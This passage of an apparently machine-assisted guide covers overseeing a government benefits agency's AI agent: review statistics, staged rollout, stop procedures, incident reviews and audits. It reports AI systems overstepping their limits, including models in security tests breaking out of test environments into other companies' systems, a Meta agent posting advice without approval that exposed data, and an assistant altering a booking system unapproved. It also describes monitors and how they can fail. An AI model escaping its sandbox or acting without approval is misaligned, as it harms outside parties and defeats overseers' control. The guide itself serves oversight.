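The rule of three assumes that each case is a separate test, which is often untrue. Suppose a postal strike returns hundreds of letters in one week. The agent may handle all of them correctly for the same reason, in which case officers who review 300 learn little more than they would from the first few.

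A standard correction divides the number of reviews by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of cases in each group of similar cases and r is how strongly results within a group are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If the agency's 3,000 reviews come in groups of ten and r is 0.5, the divisor is 5.5 and the reviews are equivalent to about 545 independent ones. The agency can then claim only that the failure rate is below 1 in 180, rather than below 1 in 1,000.

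The agency will rarely know r, but it can limit the problem by spreading reviews over different weeks, offices and types of case. It should also review no more than one or two cases with the same obvious cause. Random selection from a single week isn't enough, because all the cases from that week may share the same conditions.

### Why a model update restarts the count

The reviews are evidence only about the model whose actions were reviewed. A new version may be better on average and still fail on cases that the old one handled well, so 3,000 clean reviews of the old model can't be used to set an upper limit on the new one's failure rate. The same applies to reviews done before a change to the agent's standing instructions or tools, at least for the actions that the change could affect.

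IMDA recommends deciding in advance which changes trigger a review. Its list includes model updates, changed tools, new business conditions, worse performance and new regulations. Small refinements to instructions can get a lighter review, while a new model or more autonomy may need a full one. Even small refinements need some caution, since one added sentence about returned letters could alter every suspension the agent proposes.

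Restarting from zero after every update would take a lot of officers' time and might tempt the agency to keep an old model with known faults. The agency can avoid most of this work by replaying old cases. Under the US contract clause described earlier, a buyer gets 30 days' notice of a new model. In that time, the agency could run the new model on the 3,000 cases its officers have already reviewed, with the gateway discarding the results. Where the new model proposes the same action as the old one, the earlier review still applies. If the two differ in 150 cases, officers can check those in 15 hours instead of spending 300 hours checking all 3,000.

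Replay can miss problems because it includes no kinds of case that have arisen since the original reviews, and an agent may behave differently on two runs of the same case. The agency should therefore move suspensions back one stage for the first few weeks after an update, even if the replay goes well. Singapore's starter kit for testing agents, launched in October 2026 after reports of agents acting in unintended ways, may help with the preparation. According to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026), it checks the tools an agent used, the data it accessed and the decisions it made.

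### Which actions to bring under control first

Kang sets out six phases for regulated firms. A firm first installs logging and monitoring, before any agent has permission to deploy code. Next, it runs its software for sorting tasks by risk in observation mode, compares the results with human judgement and adjusts the software. In the next three phases, the firm turns on enforcement, first for internal tools, then for code that affects customers, and finally for code used in functions such as credit approval, where a person must approve both the plan and the deployment. In the last phase, the firm reclassifies tasks based on the evidence.

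Starting with low-risk code makes sense if agents are not yet working on the riskier code, because the firm can find faults in its controls where they do little damage. But if agents are already writing credit-approval code, this order leaves the most dangerous work uncontrolled for longest. The firm should then either take the agents off that code or begin enforcement there. The benefits agency would face the same choice if it added an oversight layer to an agent that was already suspending payments.

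Kang estimates that firms would keep 84 to 97% of the speed of unsupervised coding agents. The range depends on assumptions about how many tasks fall into each group and how much oversight slows each group, and Kang has no data from firms that use the scheme. Sorting tasks matters because, in the middle estimate, only 10% of them need the strictest oversight, so even cutting their speed almost in half has little effect on the total.

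Dayos, an automation company in another of IMDA's case studies, sorted its internal IT requests in a similar way before its agent went live. The agent resolves about 60% of requests itself, mostly password resets, access requests and status inquiries, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos treats all the requests the agent resolves itself as fully reversible, which is doubtful for password resets. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, a second reset does not undo the exposure of anything the impostor has already read. Sorting by risk depends on the judgement behind each label, so the agency's risk function should check a few labels by asking how someone could abuse the action.

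### A timetable with deadlines: email in the US government

An organisation can also stay in observation mode for years, because nothing forces it to decide whether to start blocking. The US government avoided this by setting a timetable when it tackled emails that criminals had forged to look as if they came from government addresses. The email standard DMARC lets the owner of an address tell other mail servers what to do with messages that fail a check on their origin. Servers deliver these messages as usual under "none", but can send the owner reports, and refuse them under "reject".

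On 16 October 2017, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to adopt the standard in steps. The directive, CISA's *BOD 18-01*, gave agencies 90 days to set a policy of at least "none" and name an address to receive reports, and one year to reach "reject" for all their main domains and every host that sends mail. Agencies also had to send summary reports to a national cybersecurity centre once it was ready to receive them, so that one team could see forgeries across the whole government.

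The reports served the same purpose as observation mode. If an agency found that a contractor was sending its newsletters from servers that failed the check, it could fix the problem before moving to "reject", which would otherwise have blocked the newsletters.

At the first deadline, in January 2018, only 15% of executive-branch domains were at "reject", according to eWeek's *US Government Enforces DMARC Email Security Reject Policies*. A specialist interviewed in the article saw remarkable progress after that, but doubted that every domain would meet the October deadline. L-Soft's *What is Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 18-01?*, a page from an email software company's manual, describes agencies as predictably slow. Even so, when the October deadline arrived, Linux Today's *DMARC Email Security Adoption Soars as US Government Deadline Hits* said the programme had significantly advanced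 email security over the year.

The specialist advised companies to start with "none" and take their time. Starting there is reasonable, but a company without a deadline may never finish. The directive's deadlines appear to have helped, though it is hard to tell by how much without a comparable group of agencies that had no deadlines. Forged email is also an easier problem than a wrongful suspension, because a message passes or fails a technical check, while officers can disagree about whether a suspension was right.

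The benefits agency should set a date for leaving observation mode, perhaps 12 weeks after launch. If the monitor hasn't passed its test by then, the agency should keep the agent's powers at the pilot level, or reduce them, until the monitor passes, rather than turn on blocking anyway or simply extend the deadline. That way the people who want to expand the agent also have a reason to fix the monitor.

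### Taking permission back: driverless cars in California

California permits driverless cars in stages. Companies need separate permits to test with a safety driver, to test without one and to offer the public a commercial service. The state can also withdraw permissions. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune reported this in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Waymo, which says there were no injuries or collisions, then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Its cars continued to drive on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

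An order like that would restrict only the type of road where the problem had occurred, and the state could issue it before anyone was injured. The benefits agency could restrict its agent in the same way. If the agent starts to misread returned mail, the agency can withdraw the agent's power to suspend payments in those cases but still let it update addresses. This is possible only if the gateway can distinguish the cases, so the agency should set permissions by type of task as well as by tool. Some faults require shutting down the whole agent, which needs separate preparation.

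The agency needs a separate count for each kind of action it wants to release from approval, because a good overall record may show little about any one kind. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in California, has published analyses in which its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But construction closures make up very few of the miles that any car drives, so an average shows little about how driverless cars behave there. Likewise, a long record of address updates without errors gives no assurance about suspensions.

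### The case against waiting

The main objection to staging is that it lets people suffer harm the agency could have prevented. The agent, running at full scale for eight weeks while the monitor only observed, would wrongly suspend about 560 claimants' payments. At its low threshold, the monitor would have flagged roughly 500 of them. The agency would find it hard to explain to those claimants why it let flagged mistakes go ahead in order to collect statistics.

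Keeping the pilot small addresses much of this objection. The agent would propose about 28 wrongful suspensions in eight weeks at 5% of the volume, and officers would review every one. If they caught 90%, about three would get through. However, the rest of the agency would wait longer for the agent, which matters if the old process was also slow or made mistakes.

If the agent is already running at full scale, the agency has to compare the harm on both sides. The daily numbers below use the low threshold for suspensions and the high one for everything else.

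| | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Suspensions | 9 of 10 | about 8 |
| All other actions | 7 of 10 | about 39 |

The agency should hold flagged suspensions from the first day. If a hold is mistaken, someone who no longer qualifies is paid for slightly longer, until an officer clears the case. This does some harm, particularly if the agency later tries to recover money the person has spent, but a day's delay keeps the sum small. If the monitor misses a wrongful suspension, someone could lose her home. For other actions, the monitor would stop more than five harmless actions for each harmful one, and some of those would be payments that claimants need. The agency should first observe these actions and improve the monitor before letting it hold them.

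Blocking from the start is justified when the rule is exact and legitimate actions almost never break it. For example, an agent that has no reason to change bank details can be blocked from doing so without a trial period. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in IMDA's case studies, takes this approach with an agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the largest total transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. A payroll transfer is hard to recover, and the director knows roughly what the total should be, so the company would learn little from first watching the agent exceed the limit.

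Even an exact rule can do damage if it stops a task halfway. Suppose the agent tells a claimant by letter that her payment will rise, and the gateway then blocks the increase because it is above the agent's limit. She may sign a lease relying on the letter. Before the agency turns on a block, it should run the whole task in a test copy of its systems and check which steps are already complete when the block takes effect. In this case, the gateway should hold the letter until the payment system has accepted the increase.

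## Stopping a system, keeping services running and learning from incidents

Blocking a task halfway through can leave a claimant relying on a letter that is no longer true. Stopping the whole AI agent can leave thousands of claimants in that position at once, and the 20,000 actions it takes each day go undone. The agency therefore has to plan for both kinds of stop in advance.

### Four kinds of stop

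The table lists the kinds of stop from mildest to most severe. Credentials are the keys and passwords that give the agent access to other systems.

| Stop | What it does | What it leaves unfinished | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause a task | The gateway lets through no more actions in that task | A half-finished case, such as a letter sent but a payment not yet changed | One case, or one type of case, looks wrong |
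| Revoke credentials | The payment system refuses the agent's requests | Requests that the payment system has accepted but not yet carried out | The agent is misusing one tool |
| Return to an earlier version | The previous model, instructions or tools take over | Every wrong record that the newer version made | The fault began with an update |
| Shut down | The agent does nothing at all | All of the day's work | Nobody knows the cause |

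While a task is paused, the claimant may send in a new form that makes the work already done out of date, so the agent should start the task again from the beginning.

Revoking credentials works only if the payment system checks them at every request. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns of systems that check permissions only once, at start-up. An agent in such a system could keep using its access after it has been revoked. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop raised a further problem: agents reach several systems at once, so isolating one machine may not contain them. The agency needs a list of every credential the agent holds and one command that revokes them all.

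An earlier version helps only if it still works. Benefit rates may have changed since the agency last used it, or the model company may have withdrawn the old model.

An organisation that has prepared only a complete shutdown will have to use it for small faults too. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) warns of excessive suspensions where staff can't see the cause of a fault or contain it locally. Saul (2026), who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to draw up a decision tree in advance. It should show what they can isolate without breaking the service and what the consequences of doing nothing would be. If the duty lead still can't tell which stop is enough, she should choose the larger one and narrow it later.

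### What a stop cannot undo

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) described a case from August 2026 in which an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and could not put the customer back. Switching off the assistant would not have restored the customer's place. ASD recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly when they may affect other people or outside services.

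Before launch, the benefits agency should record who can reverse the actions of each of the agent's tools and how long they have to do it. The agency can correct a wrong address itself in a minute. It can also restart a suspended payment and pay the arrears, but this won't restore a tenancy the claimant has already lost. It needs a bank's help to recover money sent to the wrong account. Nobody can reverse the disclosure if a letter reveals a claimant's new address to a violent former partner.

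Repairs should cover everything since the fault began, which may be long before the first alarm. Suppose a changed instruction causes wrongful suspensions from 9 a.m. on Monday, and the duty lead stops the agent at 3 p.m. on Wednesday. In those 54 hours the agent takes about 45,000 actions, including 900 suspensions. Officers would need 90 hours to check the suspensions alone, at six minutes each. The agency should restart all 900 payments immediately and check the cases afterwards. Some people who no longer qualify will get money for a few more days, but nobody will miss the rent because they are waiting for an officer to check their case.

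### Knight Capital, August 2012

The US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because a faulty trading system ran for 45 minutes. The system did not use AI. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock trading.

The system split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Knight had written new code for it that reused an old switch. Years earlier, the switch had turned on a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005, Knight moved the code that stopped Power Peg once it had filled an order, and did not retest the function. In late July 2012, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the system's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On that server, the switch still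 turned on Power Peg.

From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails warning of an error it named "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Nobody acted on the warning before the market opened at 9:30.

The eighth server then responded to 212 customer orders by sending out millions of its own. Knight made more than 4 million trades, which left it with about $3.5 billion in unintended share purchases and $3.15 billion in unintended sales. The final loss averaged about $10 million a minute. Senior staff saw a huge position building in one account as soon as the market opened. That account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display the limit, and nothing stopped the orders when the account passed it.

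Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technology team looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. Those servers then began to run Power Peg too, which made the problem worse.

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls that prevent erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. If the losses had built up evenly, disconnecting the system after five minutes would have limited them to about $50 million, even if staff had not yet found the cause.

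### A written procedure for the benefits agency

The agency's procedure should be short, because the duty lead will read it under pressure.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Officers cancel 20 suspensions in a day, or five with the same cause in an hour; the monitor or the log fails for ten minutes; the payment system has an action that the log lacks; or the agent uses a power it should not have |
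| Person authorised | The duty lead; the system owner and the head of risk can each act without her |
| Time limit | 15 minutes from the trigger; if nobody has decided by then, the gateway holds all suspensions automatically |
| Manual fallback | Existing payments continue, and 13 trained officers handle urgent cases by hand |
| Notices | The helpline and the contractor within an hour, the executive owner the same day, affected claimants within two working days |
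| Restart | The executive owner signs a decision that lists the cause, the repair, the test results and the remaining risk |

The agency can derive the first trigger from its normal numbers. The monitor flags about nine harmful suspensions a day, so officers usually cancel about nine. If the cases are independent, chance alone would produce a day with 20 or more only about once in two and a half years, so a day like that almost certainly means something has changed.

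In 15 minutes the agent takes about 210 actions, including four suspensions. The agency can tolerate a delay of that length, but at Knight it would have cost about $150 million. Participants in the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may develop faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Systems that can fail that quickly need an automatic stop. The agency's gateway should also hold all suspensions as soon as the monitor fails, without waiting for the duty lead.

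In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published voluntary practices for incidents with highly capable AI agents. They wrote them mainly for organisations that train and test such agents, but much of the advice suits deployers. They ask for policies on when to shut agents down, including when a monitor fails or somebody tampers with it, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. ("SI" is short for super intelligence, the US administration's term for AI.)

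If the agent is stopped and officers need six minutes to do each of its actions by hand, a full day's work would take 2,000 hours, or 250 people working eight hours each. The agency can't keep 250 people in reserve, so it has to decide what can wait. Suspensions and routine letters can wait, but an increase for someone who is short of money can't. If 5% of actions are urgent, 13 officers can handle them. The agent may also be able to keep doing part of its job without access to payments, such as drafting letters for officers to check and send.

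After a five-day stop, about 95,000 actions would be waiting. The agent could clear them in another five days by working at double speed, but the monitor would then raise about 126 alerts a day instead of 63. The agency would need four reviewers on duty rather than two. If it doesn't have four, it should slow the agent down.

The October practices, as summarised in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, set conditions for restarting a system. Operators should rebuild it from a version they have verified and confirm that the monitors, logs and shutdown controls work. They should also check that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

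Replays can be misleading because an agent may behave differently each time. If the fault appears in one run out of five, there is about an 11% chance that it won't appear in any of ten repeat runs. The agency can test its gateway more reliably by resending the exact requests from the log instead of asking the agent to produce new ones. The agency should then restart in the pilot office with 5% of the cases.

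In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, runs a 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. The benefits agency could run a similar drill every quarter. This would teach people who does what, but it couldn't show whether the controls work.

The agency should therefore stop the real agent for an hour on a quiet morning twice a year. The head of risk sends the duty lead a false trigger without warning, and staff record how long the stop takes and how many actions go through after it. Meanwhile, the fallback officers handle the hour's 40 or so urgent cases. The drill may reveal that the payment system accepts credentials for half an hour after they are revoked, or that the officers have lost access to the forms they need. One drill a year should take place when the duty lead is away.

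### Losing a supplier

The agency may also lose an agent that is working properly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). If the benefits agency's agent had depended on one of these models, the agency would have been without its agent for 19 days, in which the agent would normally have taken 380,000 actions. Thirteen officers could have done the 19,000 urgent ones. The rest would have waited, including many that become urgent after a week or two.

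Contract terms offer little protection here because a supplier can promise notice only of its own decisions, not a government's. The agency needs a second model that already works with its gateway. An older model from the same company is the easiest choice and would have been enough if the order covered only the newest two models. A model from another company also protects against a dispute, a bankruptcy or a failure that affects everything the first company sells.

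The second model has no record of clean reviews at the agency, so it should start with fewer powers. It could update addresses and draft letters while officers decide every suspension. The agency should test it on old cases every few months, because a fallback last tried when the contract began may not work with the current forms.

### When people act on an agent's advice

The procedure so far assumes that the agent did the damage itself, but at Meta in March 2026 an employee caused an incident by following an agent's advice. An engineer had asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question from the company's internal forum, and the agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. An employee followed its incorrect advice, which let engineers see sensitive company and user data without authorisation. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at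 Meta* reports that the exposure lasted nearly two hours, while ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports more than two. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said that nobody had mishandled user data.

According to Futurism's *Panic Stations*, a Meta spokesperson stressed that the agent had made no technical changes. This is a weak defence of the company's controls, because the agent could publish advice to colleagues without approval, and an employee acting on that advice could open up access to the data. Revoking the agent's credentials would not have closed that access. The benefits agency should therefore treat its own agent's advice to staff as one of the agent's actions. If the agent has been giving officers a wrong rule about returned mail, the duty lead has to withdraw the advice and find the cases where officers followed it.

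### Security tests that reached real companies

In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google entered outside organisations' systems during security tests. All three companies had used the same testing firm, Irregular. Anthropic has published the most about what went wrong internally, so most of the evidence is its own account.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected. The earliest incidents happened in April, and neither company knew of the error until July. Anthropic acknowledges that the two companies could have checked every internet connection beforehand and watched the logs as the tests ran.

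Anthropic began to look for incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed a similar one on 21 July, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and entered another firm's systems. Anthropic started to search 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. It found three incidents by the next day and notified the three affected organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had noticed nothing. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the search missed a fourth incident. Anthropic later widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more.

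Meta's case became public in August. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold) quotes a spokesperson who attributed it to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Meta promised a full retrospective once it had investigated (Fortune, 2026). Google's case happened in May, and the company confirmed it in September, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog, which also names Irregular as the tester (Willison, 2026).

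Meta's explanation may be accurate, but a company that blames its contractor has less reason to examine its own checks. Anthropic decided to approach the repairs as if it were solely responsible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to the models' behaviour and partly to weak operational security, including too much reliance on a single layer of defence. The company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

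Anthropic then paused its external cyber tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. Before resuming, it installed software that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It asked its testing partners to check that the test environment was isolated before every test, state the limits in the instructions and monitor each run. It also paused riskier training environments. It resumed most within weeks but kept some paused until people could review them.

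The benefits agency and its contractor could easily make the same mistake, each assuming that the other has disconnected the test copy of the agent from the live payment system. The agency can check by sending a harmless request from the test copy and looking for it in the live system's records.

### Reviewing an incident

Every stop should lead to a review, and so should near misses, such as a batch of wrongful suspensions that officers caught in time. The October practices define an incident as something an agent does without being instructed to, which excludes actions that an attacker tricked it into. The agency should count both kinds of action as incidents, because either can leave a claimant without her rent.

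The review should establish when the fault began, when the first evidence of it appeared, when somebody recognised it, and when the stop took effect. At Knight, the longest gap between these points was from the faulty installation in late July to the first email on 1 August, and the SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have averted the loss. The agency should also preserve the agent's exact version and instructions, its logs and any requests the gateway refused. It should list the affected cases and what it did to repair each one.

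The agency should first tell affected claimants, who may be missing a payment or relying on a false letter. It should then tell the contractor and the model company, because other customers may have the same fault. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security company's co-founder, objects that the October practices neglect the organisations that agents harm. It notes that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach. That figure doesn't show how long OpenAI had known about the breach, so the agency should record separately how long it took to discover a fault and how long it then took to report it.

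National Law Review advises organisations to carry out investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so that they can keep some documents out of court. This can also keep the review's findings from the staff who need them. The agency could put its legal advice in a separate document and share the facts and the repairs with staff.

**What to change.** Knight had an earlier chance to learn in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote live prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but the SEC found that it never broadly considered whether it could stop erroneous orders from any of its systems, whatever the cause.

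Suppose the benefits agency finds that its agent suspended 40 claimants because their mail was returned during a postal strike. The agency could take away the agent's power to suspend anyone on returned mail alone, add such cases to the ones that test the monitor, and check whether the disability and pensions agents treat returned mail the same way. This would be better than just telling the agent to ignore returned mail from the affected streets. Managers may also want to lower the alert threshold for everything, but that would add about 35 hours of review a day, more than a rule aimed at the cause would.

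Each change needs an owner and a date, and the head of risk should check three months later whether it worked. If there have been no similar faults, the agency could consider returning the power, starting again in observation mode.

### Why staff may not report

Reviews depend on people reporting what they saw. An officer who approved a wrongful suspension may not report it because she fears blame, is busy, or thinks the error is too small to matter. She may also have reported something before and heard nothing back, as happened to the compliance officer who warned about Robodebt.

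Staff may also mistake a true warning for a false alarm. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use too long. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. The agency could have a second officer check a sample of dismissed warnings.

Anthropic describes its own approach as a "blameless postmortem", a review that looks for causes without punishing people for honest mistakes. The agency should promise the same protection to anyone who reports an error promptly, but not to people who conceal an error or mislead an investigation. The promise also has to cover managers, who will otherwise discourage reports that make their own department look bad.

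A low number of reports may mean that little has gone wrong or that staff are keeping quiet. The agency can check by looking at errors found in other ways. If claimants' appeals reveal 30 wrongful suspensions that officers had already noticed, and officers had reported only six of them, the reporting rate is 20%. Managers should expect the number of reports to rise as this rate improves, and should not take the rise as a sign that the agent is getting worse. To encourage reporting, the agency could make the form short enough to complete in two minutes and answer each report by the same deadline as other written warnings, saying what it changed or why it changed nothing.

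## What auditors and outside assessors check

The benefits agency's own staff test its monitor, run its drills and review its incidents. They hope for good results, so the governing board also needs someone independent to check the controls. Several kinds of auditor and assessor do this work, and how far the board can rely on them depends on who pays them, what they can see, what standard they apply and whether they can publish an unwelcome finding.

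### Who does the checking

| | Who pays | Access | Standard applied | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The agency | Almost all records and staff | The agency's own rules | Reports to the governing board, usually in private |
| Paid external auditor | The agency | Whatever the contract allows | Criteria agreed with the agency | The agency usually decides |
| Certifier | The agency | Documents, interviews and a sample of records | ISO/IEC 42001 | The certificate is public, but the audit report usually isn't |
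| Public audit office | Taxpayers | Records the law entitles it to see | Law, government policy and good practice | Publishes its own reports |
| Regulator | Taxpayers or a levy on the industry | Records it can legally demand | The law it enforces | Can usually publish its decisions |
| Assessor inside an AI company | Varies; some accept no payment | Offices, staff and internal systems, within agreed limits | None agreed | Publishes after the company has removed confidential material |

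Internal audit sees the most, but it can do little if the board ignores its reports. An outside firm is more independent of the agency's managers, but the agency still chooses what the firm checks. The agency could ask it to check only whether officers answer alerts within an hour, then advertise a good result as proof that the agent is safe.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages its AI, which may be less than buyers assume. The international standard, published in December 2023, sets requirements for the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews that make up an AI management system. The organisation works through a list of reference controls and may leave some out if it justifies doing so. A certifier checks these arrangements and normally returns every year until the certificate expires after three years. The standard sets no minimum recall for a monitor,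 so the agency could in principle hold a valid certificate while its monitor missed half of all wrongful suspensions, provided the agency had measured the problem and had a process for dealing with it.

A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, followed in July 2025 and applies to the certifiers. It sets out what their auditors need to know and how they should plan and staff an audit. This makes certificates from different firms easier to compare, but a buyer still has to check what each one covers. The contractor's certificate might cover the team that builds its helpline chatbot but not the team that builds the rent-support agent.

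Public audit offices such as GAO, which reported on federal AI inventories, don't need the audited organisation's money or its permission to publish. New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, has audited AI oversight in both state agencies and New York City. *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight* (Werner, 2025) reports that state agencies were largely left to regulate their own use of AI. The later city audit found, among other weaknesses, that the city relied on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools, but that doesn't show the list is complete.

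A public audit office can examine only a few subjects a year, so the benefits agency might wait a long time for an audit. The agency should have internal audit check its high-tier systems every year and bring in an outside firm every few years to check internal audit's work too.

### An audit of the benefits agency

Suppose the gateway must hold every flagged suspension until a case officer has decided on it, and internal audit examines this control over the past year. The auditor has to find out whether the control is well designed, operated all year and catches cases known to be bad.

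She begins with the design, asking whether the control would prevent wrongful suspensions if everyone followed it. She traces one suspension from the returned letter to the payment system and reads the list of tools the agent can call. One tool lets the agent suspend up to 50 claimants in a single request. The gateway holds the request, but the officer's screen shows only the first claimant, so even a careful officer can't review the others. The agency has to fix this before testing how officers handle such requests is worthwhile.

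The design is sound for ordinary suspensions, so she next checks whether the control operated all year. The monitor flags about 17 suspensions a day, or roughly 6,100 a year. Before choosing a sample, she compares the monitor's list of flags with the gateway's list of holds and the payment system's list of suspensions. If she sampled only from the gateway's list, she would miss any flagged suspension that the gateway had failed to hold.

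She then selects 60 alerts. She counts an alert as a lapse if the suspension took effect before anyone decided, if the person who decided lacked the authority to do so, if the officer never opened the claimant's file, or if the payment system's record differs from the officer's decision. She writes this definition down before she looks at any case, because otherwise managers will argue that a lapse was only a technicality.

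If she finds no lapses, the rule of three lets her be 95% confident that the lapse rate is below about 5% (3/60). But 5% of 6,100 is about 300 suspensions, so there could still have been a lapse on most days of the year. If the true rate were 1%, she would have a 55% chance of finding no lapses. A single lapse in the sample would raise her upper limit to just under 8%.

| Alerts checked, no lapses found | Lapse rate is probably below | Lapses this could still mean in a year |
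|---|---|---|
| 25 | About 11% | About 690 |
| 60 | About 5% | About 300 |
| 300 | About 1% | About 60 |

The sample can also miss lapses that fall close together. Suppose somebody turned the hold off for two weeks in August to clear a backlog. A random sample of 60 alerts has about a one in ten chance of including none from those weeks. The auditor can avoid this by taking one alert from every week and choosing the remaining eight at random. She should also read the gateway's record of changed settings for the whole year, which takes an hour and would show that the hold was turned off.

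Neither test shows whether the officers' decisions were right. To check that, the auditor needs cases she already knows are wrongful suspensions. The agency inserts such cases, but the monitoring team has seen them and may have adjusted the monitor until it caught them. She therefore writes 50 new cases based on recent tribunal rulings and submits them through the gateway without telling the team. The monitor flags 30, and officers cancel 24 of those suspensions.

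The control caught 24 of her 50 cases, or 48%. In the agency's own tests, the monitor flagged 90 of 100 cases and officers cancelled 72. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since her result is consistent with a true rate between about 35% and 61%. The most likely explanation is that the monitor has learned the old cases better than wrongful suspensions in general. The agency should stop quoting the 72% figure, and internal audit should keep its own cases secret so that it can use them again.

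An audit of this kind can't establish that the agency is suspending the right people. If the rules for suspension are unlawful, officers can apply them perfectly and the auditor will find no lapses. The Ombudsman's 2017 report on Robodebt shows the danger of treating an outside review as proof of legality when officials control the facts the reviewer sees. The sample of alerts also contains no actions that the monitor failed to flag, and the results on known bad cases apply only to the model the auditor tested.

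The auditor should state those limits beside the findings in her report, and list who is responsible for each repair and the deadline. She should test the repairs herself a few months later. Otherwise the board would have only the agency's word that it has fixed, for example, the screen for group suspensions, and would again be relying on the people whose work it wanted checked.

### New York City's audit law

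New York City's Local Law 144 makes audits compulsory for automated tools that employers use to choose people for jobs or promotion. The employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and give candidates ten business days' notice that it uses the tool. The city began to enforce the law on 5 July 2023.

Local Law 144 requires the auditor to calculate the share of each group that the tool selects and divide it by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough warning sign, but the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

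According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules leave open how auditors get access to the tool, what evidence they should collect and how they should interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) report further difficulties with the reliability of the data, the range of demographic groups and the choice of metrics. They work for an audit firm that sells software for these tests, which gives them both first-hand experience and a commercial interest. Poor records also make audits harder. *Pramana* (2026), which proposes a way to attach evidence to each claim an AI system makes, notes that an auditor of a closed hiring tool has to reconstruct each candidate's score from logs afterwards.

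Few employers published the required documents. Only 19 audits linked to the law appeared in its first six months, according to research cited in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the documents from 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

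Outsiders can't tell whether the more than 95% of these employers without a published audit broke the law. The law applies only if the tool's output substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test. A company that scores every applicant by software can decide that its recruiters give the score no more weight than an interview, and publish nothing. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing audit may mean that the employer broke the law, that the law doesn't cover its tool, or that it has no tool.

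The same discretion may also skew the results of published audits. Nearly all of the audits Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8. Hiring tools may really produce such even results, but an employer with a bad result also has a strong reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it. Readers can't tell from the published audits which explanation is right.

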